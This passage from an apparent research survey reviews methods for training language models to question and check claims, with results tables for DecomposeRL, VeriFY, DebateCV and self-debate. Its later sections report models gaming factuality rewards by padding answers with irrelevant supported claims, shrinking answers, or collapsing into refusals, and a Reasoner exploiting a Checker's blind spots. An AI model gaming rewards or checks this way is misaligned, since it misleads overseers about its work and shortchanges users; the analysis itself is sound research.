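| Possible cause | Closest comparison | Result | What else differs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to evidence | DebateCV with the fact-checkers' evidence or none | 75.8% or 41.6% accuracy | Very little |
| Opposing roles | DebateCV or two cooperating agents | 75.8% or 75.2% accuracy | Models and prompts |
| Interaction | Qwen debate or a vote among 20 answers | 74.8% or 71.6% accuracy | Amount of text read |
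| Questioning and checking | EGSR or retrieval | SFS of 0.343 or 0.301 | Number of calls |

The last comparison cannot separate the effect of EGSR's roles from the effects of its Gate or the extra computation. EGSR needs at least three model calls, for a draft, a question and an answer, so a natural baseline would be a vote among three direct answers given the same passages. Shin left out such a vote because the information-theoretic bound does not apply to it, but planned to test it later. The comparison would still be useful to someone choosing between the two methods.

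Shin describes no condition in which one model does all of EGSR's jobs with the same evidence and number of calls. Such a condition would test whether separate roles help. The Gate also needs its own test. Removing the check from SAURON lowered its F1 by 0.03, but SAURON, unlike EGSR, judges the work of other agents. A test for EGSR could use the same drafts, questions and Checker reports twice, once with the Gate changing the text and once with the reports only attached to it. Human raters could then judge the final verdicts and how well the passages support the reasoning.

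## Training models to question and check

Most of the systems described so far rely on instructing a general model to question or check, but models often follow such instructions badly. In Debate-Augmented RAG, the debate about the search rarely added a query, even when the passages lacked the answer. In the experiment with competition mathematics, the executor usually kept its answer after correct criticism. Prompting a model to ask questions can even lower accuracy. In *DECOMPOSERL*, Roy Dipta, Padia and Ferraro (2026) tested eight earlier methods that split claims into questions, most of them by prompting alone. With the open model Qwen2.5-7B, these methods averaged between 75.2% and 81.9% on nine collections of claims, while the same model reached 83.7% when asked directly for a verdict.

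Training changes the model instead of the prompt. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to imitate example outputs. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own outputs, a reward function scores them, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. Several methods below compare the scores of different attempts at the same prompt. If four attempts score 3, 2, 2 and 1, training favours the first and discourages the last. If all four score the same, the model learns nothing from them.

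### Rewards for good questions

Roy Dipta and colleagues' method, DecomposeRL, trains one model to perform every step of checking a claim against a document. The model notes the parts of the claim and writes at least two questions, answering each from the document before writing the next. It then labels the claim "supported" or "refuted". The rewards are meant to make its questions useful, informative and diverse.

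To measure usefulness, Roy Dipta and colleagues first had a judge model rate how relevant each question was. It gave almost every question about 0.9 out of 1, including tangential ones. They replaced the rating with a test of what each answer contributes. The judge reads the claim and the answers, without the document, and gives a verdict. It then does this again with one answer missing:

| Verdict with all answers | Verdict without this answer | Score |
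|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | +1 (necessary) |
| Right | Right | +½ (redundant) |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 (neutral) |
| Wrong | Right | −1 (harmful) |

The whole response gets the lowest score among its questions, so good questions can't make up for a harmful one. In the Riverton example, the question about how people travelled before 2014 scores +1 because its answer shows that the explanation is false. The question about when fares ended scores +½ because the verdict would be the same without its answer, so the response also scores +½. When a single answer is enough to refute a claim, any other question is redundant, so no response can score higher than +½.

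The reward for informative questions multiplies three factors: whether the document answers the question, the fraction of five checks for clarity and focus on a single point that the question passes, and whether the model's answer is correct. If the document answers the question and the question passes all five checks, but the model answers incorrectly, the reward is 1 × 1 × 0 = 0. Adding the factors would give the same question two thirds of the maximum reward.

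If the model answers "I don't know", the reward leaves out the third factor but keeps the first, so that response earns credit only if the judge thinks the document contains the answer. The question about people over 60 in the Drug X trial would score zero because the report has no figure for them, even though this question showed why the trial couldn't settle the claim.

To score diversity, software measures how similar each question after the first is to the most similar earlier one, adds up these similarities, divides by the total number of questions and makes the result negative. For example, if the second and third of three questions had similarities of 0.9 and 0.3, the set would score −0.4.

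The other four rewards cover the format, the final verdict, the number of questions (compared with a reference from GPT-5 mini) and whether the judge can reach the right verdict from the answers alone. That last test resembles the task of AVeriTeC's second annotator, who also saw only questions and answers. The total reward is the sum of all seven.

### DecomposeRL's data and results

Roy Dipta and colleagues started with 155,506 claims from 14 collections and kept 5,464. They removed near-duplicates, very short documents and claims that needed fewer than two questions. They also ran the checking model MiniCheck-7B on each claim and kept those where its confidence in the assigned label was between 0.3 and 0.8. A model learns little from easy claims, and when MiniCheck confidently disagrees with a label, the label may be wrong. But the filter also discards correctly labelled hard claims that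 MiniCheck confidently gets wrong.

The results are balanced accuracies for models of the same size:

| Method | Nine collections | CoverBench | LLM-AggreFact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, verdict only | 83.7% | 52.5% | 74.9% |
| Untrained, step by step | 83.3% | 59.7% | 77.2% |
| MiniCheck-7B | 80.5% | 54.6% | 80.3% |
| DecomposeRL | 86.3% | 62.5% | 77.0% |
| DecomposeRL, 10% of labels | 84.6% | 60.6% | 78.7% |

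The gains are real but modest. Of the last two columns, only CoverBench tests the model on unfamiliar data. Roy Dipta and colleagues present both columns that way, but their breakdown of the training set lists 1,069 claims from LLM-AggreFact, more than from any other source. DecomposeRL beat step-by-step prompting by 2.8 points on CoverBench. On LLM-AggreFact, training with all the labels brought no improvement over step-by-step prompting.

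The usefulness reward mattered most outside the nine collections. Removing it lowered accuracy by 0.1 points on those nine but by an average of 4.8 points on the other two. Removing the diversity reward lowered it by 0.6 points on the nine and by an average of 3.2 points on the other two.

### Checking answers from memory

DecomposeRL's model always has a document to consult. Altinisik, Fatehkia and colleagues (2026), in *Do I Really Know?*, train models to check what they remember. Their method, VeriFY, builds training examples from trivia questions:

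1. The model answers a question.
2. A larger model writes a verification question, for example by rephrasing the original or asking about something the answer implies.
3. The first model answers the verification question without seeing its earlier answer.
4. It answers the original question again, this time with the verification question and answer in view.
5. The larger model judges whether the two answers to the original question agree. The example ends with an answer if they do and an abstention if they don't.

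Altinisik and colleagues keep an example only if the first answer was right and the two agreed, or if it was wrong and they disagreed. Many examples therefore contain false answers, which a model could learn to imitate. They leave these answers in the text but exclude them from the training objective, so that the model learns to respond to mistakes without learning to write them. A stricter version excludes everything up to the last false answer.

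These are the results of the stricter version for Gemma-2-9B, an open Google model, on trivia questions it had not trained on:

| Method | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 77.0% | 22.0% | 0.9% |
| Train it to decline questions it got wrong | 64.3% | 6.9% | 28.8% |
| Decline when repeated answers disagree | 74.0% | 11.3% | 14.6% |
| VeriFY | 74.7% | 10.0% | 15.3% |

VeriFY more than halved the share of wrong answers and lowered the share of right answers by only 2.3 percentage points. It declined to answer some questions that the unchanged model had answered correctly, and these made up 4.5% of the whole test. VeriFY must therefore have correctly answered other questions, amounting to at least 2.2% of the test, that the unchanged model had not.

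For this model, comparing repeated answers worked almost as well and needed no training. VeriFY's advantage was much clearer with the smaller Qwen2.5-3B, which got 55.5% right before any change. Comparing repeated answers reduced this to 14.8%, while VeriFY kept 52.2% and cut wrong answers from 40.5% to 19.1%.

A self-check can't catch an error that the model repeats consistently. Among the HotpotQA questions Gemma answered, the share it got right rose from 44.2% to 54.3%, so almost half of its answers were still wrong. The check is also less independent in use than in the training examples. The trained model writes all the steps in one response, so its first answer is already in the context when it answers the verification question, as in the joint variant of Chain-of-Verification.

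Gemma-2-9B did not learn when to abstain after training on examples from Qwen2.5-7B, which belongs to a different model family. It declined to answer only 1.5% of questions. Altinisik and colleagues suspect that model families represent uncertainty differently.

### Requesting facts instead of recalling them

In *Distilling Reasoning Without Knowledge*, Kietkajornrit, Tarifi and Asgharbeygi (2026) train a model to plan what to look up. GPT-5.2 wrote plans for 1,596 questions. Each plan lists searches, calculations and instructions for combining the results, but contains no answers. For "How long has Elon Musk been X Corp.'s CEO?", the plan is to search for the company's CEO, check whether it is Musk, look up the start date and today's date, and calculate the difference. Checking the CEO first avoids assuming, as the question does, that Musk holds the position.

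Qwen3-8B learned to write such plans. Untrained copies of the same model then extract facts from the search results, do the calculations and write the answer. Kietkajornrit and colleagues tested the system on SEAL-0, a set of 111 questions that strong models had repeatedly failed:

| System | Right answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 2 (1.8%) | 159.9 seconds |
| Prompted planner | 7 (6.3%) | 41.1 seconds |
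| Prompted planner that reasons first | 4 (3.6%) | 107.9 seconds |
| Trained planner | 12 (10.8%) | 27.8 seconds |

The trained planner's lead of five questions over the prompted one could easily be chance, but the time saving is substantial. The trained planner saved time partly because it produced valid plans, while the prompted planner's output sometimes needed repair.

The planner writes the whole plan before any results come back. It can insert an earlier result into a later search, but it can't add a question when a search finds nothing. There is also no Checker, so if the extractor misreads a page, the error goes into the answer uncorrected.

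### Learning to judge a debate

To train DebateCV's moderator, He et al. needed debates with correct verdicts, but no public collection existed, so they generated debates about 3,068 AVeriTeC claims using the fact-checkers' evidence. The untrained moderator reached the right verdict on 2,148 claims, and they trained the new moderator to imitate those responses. For the other 920, a model called the Corrector was given the right verdict and wrote a justification for it from the debate. They then trained the new moderator to prefer each corrected response to the original mistaken one.

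With Llama 3.1 8B as the moderator, accuracy changed as follows:

| Training | Fact-checkers' evidence | Retrieved evidence | No evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 53.4% | 46.0% |
| Imitation | 81.2% | 67.2% | 46.8% |
| Imitation, then preference pairs | 83.4% | 72.0% | 65.0% |

Training by imitation helped only when there was evidence, as expected if the moderator had become better at judging arguments about evidence. Training on preference pairs added 18.2 points without evidence but only 2.2 with the fact-checkers' evidence. The moderator probably learned from the pairs which kinds of claims in AVeriTeC tend to be false, which raises accuracy on this collection but doesn't involve checking claims against evidence.

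Training also reduced the moderator's false reports of conflicting evidence from 26.2% to 1.5%. Judging whether the moderator improved overall also requires knowing how many real conflicts it still detects, because a moderator that never reported a conflict would score 0%.

### Learning to take part in a debate

*Learning from Self-Debate* trains the debaters. For each mathematics problem, the model writes eight solutions. The training program picks one solution with the most common answer and one with the second most common, and puts them in random order so that the model can't learn to prefer the first. The model reads both and solves the problem again, four or eight times depending on the model's size. Original and later solutions each earn +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one.

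The comparison is with ordinary reinforcement learning on the same problems. Five copies of each model answered questions from four mathematics tests and then debated for one round:

| Model | Training | Vote before debate | After debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | Ordinary | 32.8% | 33.6% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Self-debate | 34.1% | 35.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | Ordinary | 52.8% | 52.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | Self-debate | 54.2% | 57.7% |
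| Qwen3-8B | Ordinary | 54.2% | 53.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | Self-debate | 56.7% | 61.6% |

Debate barely helped the ordinarily trained Qwen3 models but clearly helped after self-debate training. Some of the overall gain may come from extra practice, since the Qwen3 models wrote twice as many attempts per problem. But extra practice alone doesn't easily explain why debate became more useful.

In three of the four tests, accuracy rose in the early rounds and then fell. The training also depends on problems with known answers. Because it uses no outside evidence, it can't help debaters with missing facts.

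### When the Checker's verdict becomes the reward

For open-ended answers, there is usually no answer key, so developers may use a Checker's verdicts as the reward. A system such as SAURON, which ties each verdict to retrieved evidence, could supply them. *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) describes a simple version for questions that need several facts. A model judges whether the evidence entails each sentence of the reasoning, and the reward is

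*R* = *R*(answer) + (1/*N*) × Σ *R*(sentence *j*),

where *N* is the number of sentences. This gives the Reasoner feedback on each step, but an average is easy to inflate. If a supported sentence scores 1 and an unsupported one 0, reasoning with two supported sentences out of four scores 0.5 on the second term. Adding four sentences copied from the passages raises that to 0.75, although both unsupported sentences are still there.

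Models do learn such shortcuts. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* reports an early experiment in which a model was asked who Leon Wildes was. The model wrote that he was an immigration attorney, said that few details were available, and then gave a long list of facts about immigration law. The answer contained many supported claims but little about Wildes.

The same problem appeared in the main experiments. Rewarding precision alone had already made answers less relevant. When the reward also counted supported claims, precision rose to 74.5% and the average answer had 38.3 supported claims, up from 23.5 before training. But a judge preferred these answers to the original model's only 36.9% of the time. To fix this, a third term rewards an answer when a judge model prefers it to the original model's. This works only if the other terms don't outweigh it. Even with the third term, a strong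 reward for supported claims led to a preference rate of 45.7%.

Training can also teach a model to write less. In the same paper, fine-tuning on the most precise of ten answers raised precision from 45.0% to 55.9% but cut supported claims from 23.5 to 17.5 per answer. The later reinforcement learning measured precision as *F*/(*T* + 1), where *F* is the number of supported claims and *T* the total. This partly discourages the model from deleting claims to raise its precision, because one supported claim out of one scores only 0.5, while nine out of nine score 0.9.

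*Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* gives a more extreme example. After training with FAITH, a method that learns from short answers, a model's biographies averaged 0.4 supported claims, down from 12.0. Precision rose slightly, from 35.1% to 37.4%, but the biographies were about one sentence long.

Rewards for abstaining can cause a similar collapse. KnowRL, another method in that comparison, gives +2 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and +1 for declining. If the model has a probability *p* of being right, answering earns an average of

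2*p* − (1 − *p*) = 3*p* − 1.

This is more than 1 only if *p* is above two thirds. A model facing hard questions can therefore maximise this part of the reward by declining to answer nearly all of them. In the reproduction, training runs collapsed into refusals when they used the published code's learning rate or skipped an initial stage of fine-tuning.

### Remedies and their limits

One remedy is to reward completeness as well as precision. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) scores an answer partly by how many facts it includes from a checklist prepared in advance. An answer containing only one fact, a correct one from a list of ten, has perfect precision but 10% recall. However, the checklist consists of verified facts that the original model could already state, so it suits answers from memory better than answers based on new searches.

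*Eat Your Precision* (2026) starts with a reward for covering the points in a rubric and adds the requirement that each part of the answer be correct and necessary. An answer about Wildes would then lose points for listing facts about immigration law. DecomposeRL's test with missing answers applies the same idea to questions.

*Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* trained the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model with five methods, including the three-part reward from *Learning to Reason for Factuality*. None improved substantially on the model without this training. With the three-part reward, 36% of the biographies contained supported but irrelevant claims, and the reward rose with the number of these claims. But the other methods that produced long answers had such claims at least as often, so the result doesn't show that the reward caused them. The run with the three-part reward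 also used only a tenth of the original training budget.

The Checker's mistakes affect what the model learns. Two people labelled 300 claims that VeriScore, the Checker in this comparison, had assessed. Where they agreed, VeriScore was correct on 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected. The relevance filter was similarly correct on 99% of the claims it kept but only 55% of those it removed. A model trained with these verdicts as a reward would be penalised for many relevant, supported claims, and could learn to avoid the kinds that the Checker tends to reject.

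These studies don't measure whether training leads models to cite passages that merely look relevant. The risk is plausible, because a few matching words were enough to redirect some citations in Khan and Bhuyan's experiment. A direct test would add passages that share a claim's wording but don't support it, then count how often the model cites them before and after training. The evaluation should use a different Checker from the one that supplied the reward. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* used different Checker models for training and evaluation, but both models followed the VeriScore procedure and could share its weaknesses.

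### Training the roles together

DecomposeRL trains one model to ask, answer and judge, which saves computation and lets the final verdict influence how the model asks questions. Using one model may also make the roles' mistakes more alike. None of these studies compares joint training of the roles with separate training, so the size of this effect is unknown.

Even if training improves every role, the system as a whole could get worse. Take the earlier example of a Reasoner and a Checker whose independent 10% error rates left both wrong about 1% of facts. Suppose joint training halves each error rate to 5% but raises the correlation between their errors to 0.5. Both are now wrong about

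0.05² + 0.5 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 2.6%

of facts. More than twice as many errors get past the Checker, although each role is more accurate than before.

Voting also benefits less from additional agents when their answers are correlated. *Learning from Self-Debate* derives a bound in which *N* agents with correlation *ρ* between their answers count as only *N*/(1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*) independent agents. With a correlation of 0.5, five agents count as about 1.7. The paper uses this to explain why accuracy can fall in later rounds, as the agents read increasingly similar text.

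The source of the reward matters too. In self-debate training, agreeing on a wrong answer still earns −1, because the program has the right answer. For most claims, DecomposeRL's version with few labels lacks this protection, because part of the reward treats the majority verdict among the model's eight attempts as correct. If the model misreads a document in the same way in seven attempts, this part of the reward favours them over the one correct reading. In the tests, using few labels lowered the average score on the nine collections by only 1.7 points, probably because the model was usually right already.

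A cautious design would train the Questioner and the Reasoner together but keep the Checker fixed, using one trained separately and from another model family. The Reasoner could still learn to exploit the Checker's blind spots, so people would also need to label a sample of claims before and after training. Developers could then compare the share of the Reasoner's errors that the Checker caught each time to see whether the check had become weaker, even if both models' accuracy had improved.
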